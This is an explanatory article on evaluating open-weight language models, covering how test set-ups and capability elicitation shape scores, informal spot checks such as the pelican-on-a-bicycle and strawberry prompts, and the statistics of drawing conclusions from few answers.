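# Spot checks and capability elicitation in the evaluation of open-weight language models

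## What a test of an open-weight model measures

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. When a new one appears, many of the first opinions about it rest on spot checks, informal tests in which someone types a few prompts and judges the answers by eye. Capability elicitation is slower and involves finding the prompts, tools, settings or extra training that make a model perform a task as well as it can. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

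### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the user's text, the prompt, into tokens. The model uses these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, indicating how well that token would continue the text. The model's parameters, also called weights, determine how it computes the scores. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same from one question to the next. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat this function from tokens to scores as the model proper and everything around it as background conditions.

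Other software has to turn the scores into text. It begins by converting them into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can choose. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer list. The loop ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer, or when the text reaches a length limit that the operator has set.

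Suppose the software is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time, compared with 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. By convention, a temperature of zero means that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Because the model continues from the text so far, one unlucky token early on can spoil the rest of the answer.

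### Who assembles the system

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the ways developers release models on a scale from closed to open. Near the closed end, users can reach a model only through an app or an interface that accepts requests from their own programs. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, that is, train it further on chosen examples, without giving them the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer makes the weights available to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, with no restrictions on use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most open-weight releases leave out the training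 pipeline and datasets, even though people often call these models "open source".

Test results depend heavily on who sets up the rest of the system. When a developer serves its own model, it chooses the hardware and software, and may add hidden instructions before the user's message or filter inputs and outputs. Downloaded weights come with none of this running, so each person who runs them, and each company that hosts them for others, builds their own set-up. Two people who report on "the same model" may therefore have tested rather different systems.

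### Capability and performance

A model's performance is what it did in one particular test, while its capability is what it can do under some reachable set-up. The distinction comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky distinguished in 1965 between a speaker's competence and the speech they actually produce. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps that skill even when he makes mistakes in a badly lit room. They propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", a word they keep in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models are agents.

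A model can fail a test for reasons incidental to the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a model can keep track of what someone wrongly believes. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to the wrong one.

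Success can also mislead. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Much the same is true of a model that has memorised a test's answers, and a program that picks tokens at random would eventually produce any answer. Harding and Sharadin therefore ask for reliable success over a range of questions, and for success that comes from doing the task, which rules out set-ups that supply the answer.

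This way of talking can let a model's admirers blame every failure on the set-up. The word "reachable" offers some protection, because anyone who claims a capability that a test did not show should be able to produce the set-up that shows it, and others can then run it.

### The seven parts of a score

A score on any test is a function of at least seven things:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
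| Weights | The exact version of the trained parameters |
| Serving stack | The software, number format, settings and hardware that run the model |
| Prompt | The wording and layout of the question, with any instructions and examples |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, the rule for picking tokens, the limit on length |
| Tools | Whatever the model can use while it works, such as a calculator or a command line |
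| Attempts | How many tries the model gets, and how the tester combines them |
| Grader | The person or program that finds the answer in the output and marks it |

Only the first row is part of the model. A change in any other row can change the score even when the weights stay the same.

A test might ask how many pencils remain when a shop has 7 boxes of 12 and gives away 15. A model that works in steps will first write that 7 boxes of 12 make 84, then subtract 15 to get 69. If the software stops it after eight tokens, the text ends before 69 appears and the grader marks the answer wrong. With a higher token limit, the same weights produce 69 and pass.

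Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) of school mathematics problems. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on all 1,319 test questions and changed only the length limit. The model scored 0.08% (one question) at eight tokens, 51.55% at 256 tokens and 93.18% at 1,024 tokens. The 256-token score is easier to misread than the eight-token score because it is plausible for a model that is mediocre at mathematics. It is a poor measure of the model's arithmetic, however, because 59.2% of the answers had hit the limit.

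Models that write out long reasoning before they answer need a much higher token limit. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept the limit at 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them on every question and accuracy was 8.4%. Even a limit of about 2,000 tokens can be too low. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the related model Qwen3-4B averaged 62.4 on four reasoning benchmarks with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, it averaged 31.9, and 93.3% of its attempts ran out of tokens.

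The choice of grader can have a comparable effect. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers and marked it with three different rules for locating the final number. The scores ran from 54.59% to 90.37%. The serving stack matters too. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five inference programs. As Verma says, swings as large as the one from 0.08% to 93.18% are unusual. Many changes of set-up will have a far smaller effect, but the size of the effect is hard to guess without running the test again.

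Published research often leaves out details of the test set-up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluated language models between 2022 and April 2026. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. They argue that a capability claim that omits the set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

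In elicitation, testers change the parts of the test setup that affect the score, and sometimes they also change the model's weights through fine-tuning. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists common techniques such as prompting the model to plan or break down a task, giving it tools, choosing the best of several answers, and using scaffolds, which are programs that let a model work in steps. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

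The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded test score and the score it reaches with better elicitation. A tester who had stopped at Verma's 256-token limit would have left a gap of almost 42 points because of that one setting. Gaps are usually harder to close and measure than this one. A tester can only measure a gap against the best set-up found so far, so the measured gap is a minimum, and a tester who has tried only one set-up has no estimate of it.

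Raising the token limit does not always improve a model's answers. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four open-weight models on three benchmarks at seven length limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Higher limits helped overall, but on 3 to 19% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark, a model that had been right at a lower limit was wrong at a higher one. This happened even when the researchers excluded answers that the limit had cut short. Evaluators therefore have to search for the best limit, which may not be the largest.

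### How much elicitation a question calls for

Someone choosing a model to use today should test roughly what they will run, with their own kind of prompts, on their own host and within their budget. Harding and Sharadin call this match between test and use "ecological validity". If a firm plans to run a compressed copy on a single graphics card without tools, a score that specialists obtained with an elaborate scaffold will overstate how well the model performs for the firm. A failure in the firm's own set-up matters to the firm even if another set-up would fix it.

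Deciding which of two models is better is harder, because identical settings can favour one of them. In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's tests on GSM8K, Llama-3.3 70B led OpenAI's much smaller GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at a limit of 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 92.3%, and Llama was no longer in the top two. This reversal is large enough to be statistically reliable, though some of the others they report are not. Evaluators can give both models the same budget, or they can put equal effort into finding the best set-up for each. Both methods are defensible but can produce different rankings, so whoever publishes a ranking needs to say which method was used.

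A safety evaluator usually wants to know what anyone who has the weights could make a model do, so the score has to serve as an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accordingly defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the scores particular models will achieve. The evaluator still has to limit the effort spent on the model, since with enough data and computing power one could train many skills into a model that lacked them, and the score would then reflect the training more than the original release. In its example guidelines, the evaluation organisation METR aims to measure what is likely to be accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement".

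How much capability someone can plausibly extract from an open-weight model depends on their skill and resources. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tricks, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. They recommend assessing open-weight models by what the best-resourced actors could extract through fine-tuning, and closed models as the provider deploys them. They plan for the strongest actors, even though most users have far fewer resources, because a professional team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

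### Weights that nobody can recall

The ceiling matters more for open-weight models because a release cannot be undone, whereas the developer of a closed model can still open it later. If that developer discovers a capability that its tests missed, it can change the service for every user at once. Hosting platforms can take down their copies of an open model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but determined users can still find the files elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists worst-case testing before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for open-weight models.

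Open-weight and closed models differ in degree. Thieves can steal closed weights, and users can fine-tune some closed models through the developers' services. But the largest open-weight models require so much hardware and expertise that, in Tse and colleagues' view, the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

A low score on release day describes how a model performed with the set-up used in the test. The weights stay in circulation, however, and later users can apply better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods to them. METR (2024) proposed that evaluators add a safety margin to their results for gains that the developer or outsiders might achieve after the test, particularly if someone steals the weights. Outsiders have an open-weight model's weights from the first day. They can also improve their prompts and scaffolds for a closed model, and sometimes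 fine-tune it, but unless its weights leak, they do so through a service that the developer can monitor and restrict.

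## How people spot-check new models, and why

Researchers have only recently begun to study how people test models informally. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) call this practice vibe-testing. They surveyed 51 people about it and analysed 40 public reports in which someone had compared models by hand. Their survey only partly supports the common belief that first verdicts on a model rest on a few stock prompts.

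### What users say they do

The respondents were volunteers who answered posts on sites such as X and Reddit. Of these, 47% were AI experts and another 47% had other technical backgrounds. 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, which was defined for them as forming any informal judgement through direct use, consciously or not. That figure therefore includes both people who form a view over weeks of work and people who try a few prompts on release day.

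Respondents could choose several answers when asked what they typically do:

| Typical step | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Try tasks from their own work | 73% |
| Compare the outputs of different models | 65% |
| Check tone, style or personality | 49% |
| Give vague instructions on purpose | 45% |
| Use a small set of personal test prompts | 39% |
| Re-run the same prompt | 39% |

Only 18% of respondents had a "golden prompt", a single test they always use to judge a model quickly. From one model to the next, 10% kept a consistent set of prompts, 35% kept a partly consistent set, and 51% improvised. Almost half therefore use fixed prompts to some extent, but tasks from their own work are far more common. Most respondents don't usually re-run a prompt, so they may be judging a model on one sampled answer.

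The numbers are small (the 18% is nine people), and a survey presented as a vibe-testing study will attract people who already vibe-test. The survey also had no questions specifically about open-weight models, and it cannot show how many people each tester's verdict reaches. One tester with a stock prompt and a large readership could shape more opinions than fifty people who test privately, so stock prompts may dominate public discussion even if few people use them.

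The 40 public reports came from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news sites. Itzhak and colleagues chose them for variety and concrete detail, so they can show how people test but not how often. Only two of the reports' titles name models from open-weight families. One reviewer asked two models to explain an idea to non-technical readers in terms of cooking, then compared the answers for clarity and tone. The researchers conclude that people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer, which is why two careful testers can disagree about the same pair of models.

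### A pelican on a bicycle

One stock prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle," has an unusually long public record. SVG is an image format that describes shapes and their coordinates in text, so a model that only writes text can still produce a drawing. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (October 2024), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported running the prompt on 16 models, including two sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. He chose it because he liked pelicans and was fairly sure that no such drawing yet existed for models to learn from.

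Willison has since tried the prompt on many releases, including Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5, three large open-weight models from Chinese developers that he tested in January and February 2026. He accessed all three through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies that host models. He found GLM-5's pelican very good but its bicycle frame disappointing.

On 16 April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In a blog post that day, Willison (2026) compared their responses to the prompt. A compressed 20.9-gigabyte copy of the Qwen model, running on a MacBook, drew a correctly shaped bicycle frame and a pelican with a pouch. Opus 4.7 got the frame wrong, then got it wrong in a different way on a second attempt with its reasoning set to the maximum.

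Of the seven parts of a score, this comparison held little fixed besides the wording of the prompt. Qwen ran in compressed form on a laptop and had one attempt, while Opus ran on its developer's servers and had two, at different reasoning settings. One person graded the pictures, knowing which model had drawn each. Despite the result, Willison wrote that he very much doubted the compressed Qwen model was more powerful or useful than Opus, and that the loose link he had seen between good pelican drawings and useful models no longer held.

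An obvious explanation is that Alibaba had trained the model on this prompt. Willison had argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025) that a developer who did so would get caught, because its model would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse. To check, he used a prompt he had kept in reserve, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He again preferred Qwen's drawing, partly because the model had given the flamingo sunglasses and labelled them in the code.

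A commenter on one of Willison's later posts got the opposite result. They asked the same two models for a sloth riding a skateboard and found Qwen's drawing barely recognisable and Opus's far better. They thought the pelican prompt had become polluted, whether developers had trained for it deliberately or had just collected other people's pelican drawings from the web.

Neither check is conclusive. A flamingo on a unicycle is very similar to a pelican on a bicycle, so a model trained on long-legged birds and pedals would do well on both. The sloth is less similar, but the commenter reported only one example, found in a few minutes while looking for a counterexample. They also used a hosted version of Qwen, whereas Willison had used a compressed copy on his laptop.

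Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested the suspicion more systematically. He paired eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times, which gave 1,008 pictures. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated every picture from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. That could simply mean that pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw, so Castillo fitted a statistical model that allowed for difficulty:

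score = lab + combination + lab's pelican boost + lab's bicycle boost + lab's boost for the exact pair

The "lab" term measures how well a developer's model draws in general, and the "combination" term how hard each pairing is for all the models. A developer that had trained on Willison's prompt should show a positive boost in the last three terms. No developer had a statistically significant boost for pelicans or for the pelican-bicycle pair. The largest boost for the pair was GLM-5.2's 0.35 points, well within what chance could produce. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a significant boost for bicycles, but Castillo expected about one false positive in 21 such tests.

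Castillo's design could have missed a modest effect, since the margins of error were about 0.6 points either way. It also compares each developer with the average of the seven, so if all of them had trained on the prompt equally, the "combination" term would have absorbed the boost. The models did not include Qwen3.6-35B-A3B or Opus 4.7, so the argument about the sloth remains open. Still, the models that drew good pelicans on bicycles generally drew the other combinations well too. The prompt therefore seems to be a fair test of drawing in SVG, and the April result suggests that this skill no longer tracks general usefulness. In his note on *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) praised the work and conceded that his own checks with other animals had been random and much less diligent.

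By July, Willison was telling readers not to compare models by their pelican drawings at all. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) pointed out that GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although he did not think it was as capable as Fable. The prompt also doesn't test whether models can use tools reliably over a long conversation, which he considers the most important ability in current models. He has kept running the test, including on Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but in November 2026 he was also giving top models a much larger task. He asked them to use real map data to build an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York.

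### Counting letters

Another popular spot check is to ask a model how many times a letter occurs in a word, most famously how many r's are in "strawberry". For a long time, models that could write working programs gave confident wrong answers, which looked like proof that they understood nothing.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation. The tokenizer might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives these tokens instead of individual letters. To count the r's, it must have learned how each token is spelled from its training data, and then add up the r's across tokens. The question is trivial for people because they can see the letters, but it tests an odd piece of knowledge in a model.

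Tokenization explains only part of the difficulty models have with counting letters. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked seven models a large set of questions about the letters in words of four to ten characters. They then measured how strongly properties of a word correlated with correct answers, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. For counting a given letter, the correlation averaged −0.05 for the number of tokens in the word, −0.21 for the word's length and −0.31 for the true count. Models thus did worse on longer words and on letters that occur several times, and "strawberry", with ten letters and three r's, is hard for both reasons.

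The same test shows that letter-counting reveals little about a model's general ability. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, counted letters correctly 71.7% of the time, against 61.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters. Few people would choose Mistral-7B over Llama-3.3-70B for most other work because of this result. Uzan and Pinter also note that telling a model to spell the word out first, or letting it run a line of code, reduces the problem. The models they tested are all old now, and none reasons at length before answering. A newer model that answers the strawberry question correctly may be better at spelling, or its training data may have included this much-repeated question.

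*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) makes better use of the strawberry question by treating it as a first check before a larger test. The paper describes a way to build spelling information into a model's representation of each token. The researchers put the question to a model with this change, which correctly answered 3, and to one without it, which answered 2. They then wrote 5,000 spelling questions and found that the change helped with counting but not with reversing a word, which the strawberry question could not have tested. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) likewise uses 10,000 generated examples and several phrasings, so that its results do not depend on a single word or phrasing.

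### Why people test this way

Willison has explained at length why he spot-checks models, and interviewers have asked product teams about their reasons, but nobody seems to have asked a representative group of people why they spot-check open-weight models.

There is good evidence that time pressure is one reason people spot-check new models. In a 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison counted 30 significant model releases in six months. On 5 February 2026, two major releases came out within about 15 minutes of each other. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and they report tight deadlines and few resources for evaluation. Most of those people used models through companies' online services, so extending this finding to people who try out downloaded weights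 is an inference.

In the rush to test new models, people sometimes publish their impressions before the weights are released. Willison published Kimi K3's pelican drawing on the day Moonshot AI announced the model, when the company was promising the weights "by July 27", up to 11 days later. The first public impressions of this open-weight model therefore came from a hosted service.

Cost may be another reason for spot-checking, though the evidence is more indirect. Kimi K3's pelican cost 25 cents. The testing company Artificial Analysis put the model's average cost at $0.94 per task on the company's own, harder tasks, so a thousand would cost $940. Cost limits even people who want to test properly. Castillo stopped at three drawings per combination because of an $80 budget, and Itzhak and colleagues generated only one answer per prompt in their own experiments "due to cost". Casual testers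 presumably reach that limit much sooner, but the survey did not ask about it.

Hardware limits which models people can run themselves. Willison runs open-weight models himself if they fit on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, and otherwise usually uses a hosted version. The full files for Kimi K2.5 take up 595 gigabytes, and those for GLM-5 about 1,510. He suggested that someone who wanted to run Kimi K2.5 at home might need a pair of $10,000 computers. These requirements help explain why people test hosted or compressed copies. They are a weaker explanation for why people type so few prompts, since a hosted model can easily answer a thousand. On a slow home machine, however, a full benchmark could take days, so its owner may only have the patience for a handful of prompts.

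Distrust of published scores goes back at least to 2023. *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, an Interconnects newsletter article from that year, pointed out that some developers had announced results that differed substantially from what others got when they tried to reproduce them. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. Asked what benchmarks measure badly, 61% chose fit with their own work and 41% chose style, tone or personality. Respondents did not reject benchmarks altogether, and half rated the match between their own impressions and published results at 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The perceived gap probably drives people to test models themselves, though that is an inference from the survey's results.

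Pictures and blunders are also easy to share. Willison lists this among the benefits of his pelicans, because a drawing proves that he has tried the model, and readers on the forum Hacker News ask where it is if he is late. There is no comparable evidence about why the strawberry question spread, but it was probably because anyone can check the answer in seconds and people find it funny when a capable model miscounts the letters in a word. If so, the failures that people share will tend to be the funny ones, which are not necessarily the ones that matter to users.

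### The case for spot checks

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that better metrics will not make informal checks unnecessary, because language models are too unpredictable, and the qualities that matter in a product too dependent on context, for standard tests to replace human judgement. They cite the team behind Google's NotebookLM, who struggled to measure whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining. They also found that many teams could tell that an answer was bad but could not fix it, because they could not tell whether the prompt, the software that fetches documents or the model itself had caused the problem.

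Spot checks also catch practical problems that an average score can hide. When Willison typed "hi" to Kimi K3, the service counted 86 tokens of input, which led him to suspect a hidden system prompt of about 85 tokens. On the pelican prompt, the model used 13,241 tokens of reasoning to produce 3,417 tokens of answer. In November 2026 he ran the same prompt on Claude Fable 5.2 at each of its five reasoning levels. At the highest level, the model used 128,000 tokens and returned no picture. A user would want to know these things before starting a large job, and each takes only minutes to find.

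A spot check on the tester's own work also has the advantage of resembling the intended use. Itzhak and colleagues tried to measure how much that matters. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite standard programming problems as each might ask them. The beginner's version of one problem, for example, asked for plain code and an explanation before each step. Two models then answered, and other language models compared the answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, it won. Otherwise, the judges weighed qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work.

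One comparison set OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from the same company. The figures are GPT-5.1's win rates, and GPT-OSS-20B won nearly all of the remaining comparisons:

| Imaginary user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
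| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original problems, the judges overwhelmingly preferred the small open model for every user except the advanced developer. Personalising the problems reversed that preference for the beginner and the intermediate user, while a neutral rewording made hardly any difference. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 gives short answers unless asked for more, whereas GPT-OSS-20B explains things like a tutor by default. Both models solved about 94% of the original problems, so the preferences mostly reflected how they presented a solution. The effect was weaker for two Qwen models of different sizes, where the beginner's preference did not change.

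It is uncertain whether real users would share these preferences. Six graduate students judged a sample of the same kind of comparisons. On the original problems, pairs of students agreed 94% of the time, and students agreed with the language models 89% of the time. On the personalised problems, agreement between students fell to 40%, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of −0.17 (0 is chance level). Students and language models agreed 50% of the time, also no better than chance. Itzhak and colleagues call these results inconclusive. The sample was tiny and the students found the long answers exhausting, but bias in the judging models could also explain part of the shift in preferences.

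The students were also judging on behalf of someone else, and some admitted that they did not share or understand the preferences they had to apply. People who test a model on their own work do not have that problem. They can reasonably base their own choice on their verdict even if nobody else agrees with it, but other people have much less reason to rely on it.

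## What a few answers can and cannot show

Five answers are compatible with a wide range of true success rates, which simple formulas can estimate. These formulas account only for chance. If a tester picks unusual prompts or sets up the model poorly, the score will be misleading no matter how many answers they collect.

### Five failures in a row

If a model succeeds at a kind of task with probability p and its tries are independent, it fails all of n tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a model that succeeds one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all of five tries.

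To find the highest success rate that a run of failures leaves plausible, the tester looks for the p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tries, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n. The same reasoning applies when every attempt succeeds, so five successes out of five only show that the true rate is probably above 55%.

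The usual textbook error bar does not work on samples this small. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed success rate p̂, with the standard error calculated as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). After five failures, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, which makes it look certain that the model never succeeds. After three successes in five, the interval runs from 17% to an impossible 103%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the method on simulated evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for right-or-wrong data, which gives 23% to 88% for three successes in five.

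These bounds apply to a single prompt if the tester ran that prompt five times, but they can apply to a kind of task if the tester used five different prompts for it. At a temperature of zero, five runs of the same prompt should produce the same answer, so they count as one try.

### Telling two models apart

Comparing models requires far more data. Suppose model A succeeds on 60% of tasks overall and model B on 50%, and a tester gives each of them five prompts. A scores higher only 50% of the time, the two tie 24% of the time, and B scores higher 26% of the time.

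The number of prompts that each model needs is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Here p_A and p_B are the true success rates. α is the risk of declaring a difference between two equally good models, usually set at 5%, and β is the risk of missing a real difference. A β of 20% gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The z values, 1.96 and 0.84, convert these risks into distances on the normal curve. The term in square brackets is the sum of the two models' variances for a single answer. For 60% against 50%, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 prompts per model. For 55% against 50%, it is about 1,560, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

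Testers can manage with fewer prompts if both models answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and analysing the differences. The square brackets in the formula then become

p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores, which is positive if they tend to find the same questions hard. With a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls from 385 questions to 193. Pairing helps because a question that both models get right, or both get wrong, no longer adds noise to the comparison. Small gaps remain expensive to detect. In Miller's own example, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of three points, even with pairing and no randomness in the answers.

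### Repeated answers and related questions

Part of the noise in a score comes from which questions the tester happened to pick, and part from which answers the software happened to sample. Miller separates the two:

variance of the average score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

In this formula, x is the model's long-run success rate on a particular question, and Var(x) is the variance of that rate across questions. E[σ²] is the average variance of a single answer to a fixed question, K is the number of answers per question, and n is the number of questions. Re-running prompts shrinks only the second term. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

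Sampling several answers to each question can still be worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models using millions of answers to individual questions. When both models had answered the same questions, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question made the comparisons much more precise.

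Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness without repeated sampling, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In his true-or-false example, where success rates are again spread evenly, the variance per question with one answer each is 1/4 at a temperature of either 0 or 1. At 1, two thirds of that variance comes from sampling and can be reduced by averaging repeated answers to each question. At 0, repeats don't reduce the variance because all of it comes from the questions.

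The formulas so far also assume that the questions are independent. Spot-checkers often try variations on a theme, such as counting letters in several words, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail the others. Miller corrects for such clusters with a larger standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The sums run over all pairs of different questions in the same cluster. When scores within a cluster are high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

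If a model always fails five prompts about counting letters and always passes five about arithmetic, its score is 50%, with an ordinary standard error of 16 points. The clustered standard error, which accounts for the similarity of prompts within each topic, is 35 points, the same as for two independent prompts. Large benchmarks have the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and on real results Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. The correction needs a fair number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered error bars were also too narrow on small samples.

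### Famous, tricky and amusing prompts

Miller's formulas treat a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which represents the skill the test is supposed to measure. People instead pick a spot-check prompt because it is famous, because an earlier model failed it, or because the answers are funny.

Collecting more prompts of this kind doesn't help. The expected squared error of a score is

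bias² + variance / n

and a larger n reduces only the second part. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of someone's everyday tasks but on 30% of trick questions. Five trick questions will give a rough estimate of 30%. Five hundred will give an interval of about 26% to 34%, which is a good measurement of how the model handles trick questions and a very confident error about the everyday tasks.

Sometimes the selection happens after the test. If a thousand people each try one ordinary task on a model that succeeds 95% of the time, about fifty will see it fail. If only those fifty post their results, readers will see fifty genuine failures but can't work out the failure rate from them.

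A comparison based on biased prompts can still be valid if the bias affects both models equally, but it may not. In Uzan and Pinter's letter-counting test, adding more words would only have made Mistral-7B's win over the much larger Llama model more certain. A tester who wants to know how well a model handles everyday work can list real tasks from the past month and pick some at random. Even twenty tasks chosen this way would be a fairer sample of that work than a hundred famous puzzles.

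### Presence and absence

In July 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) reminded users of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern reported that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, changing the prompt and settings eventually worked in the overwhelming majority of cases. The principle does not depend on this report, which is one enthusiast's recollection rather than a measured rate.

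One working set-up is enough to prove that a model can do a task. To prove that it can't, a tester would have to rule out every reachable set-up, and no finite number of failures does that. Confidence bounds don't solve this problem, because they describe only the success rate in the set-up the tester used.

### Web of Lies

A reasoning puzzle called Web of Lies is the best-known historical example of this mistake. It gives a chain of statements and then asks a question, such as "Ana lies. Ben says Ana tells the truth. Cal says Ben lies. Does Cal tell the truth?" Ana lies, so Ben's statement is false. That means Ben lies, so Cal's statement is true and the answer is yes.

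The puzzle comes from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests by researchers at many institutions. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues gathered its hardest tasks into BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they kept 23 tasks on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater. The Web of Lies portion has 250 questions, each with two possible answers, so random guessing scores about 50%.

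Versions of Google's PaLM model scored about 50% on one task at every size when given the standard prompt, whose examples showed only final answers. When Suzgun and colleagues used examples with step-by-step reasoning, scores rose with model size, from about 45% for the smallest model to about 100% for the largest, without any further training. From the first scores alone, it would have been natural to conclude that the models could not do the task and that making them larger would not help.

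A likely explanation is that the answer depends on every link in the chain, so a model that must answer at once has to work through all of them before it produces a word. When it writes out "Ben lies", that result becomes part of the text, and the model only has to combine it with one new statement in the next step.

A larger test would not have prevented the mistake. With 250 questions, the margin of error around 50% is about six points, so the chance-level scores were already reliable, but they measured the wrong set-up. The new prompt didn't help every model. The smallest scored 45%, which is within the margin of error around chance, so it showed no sign of the ability under either prompt.

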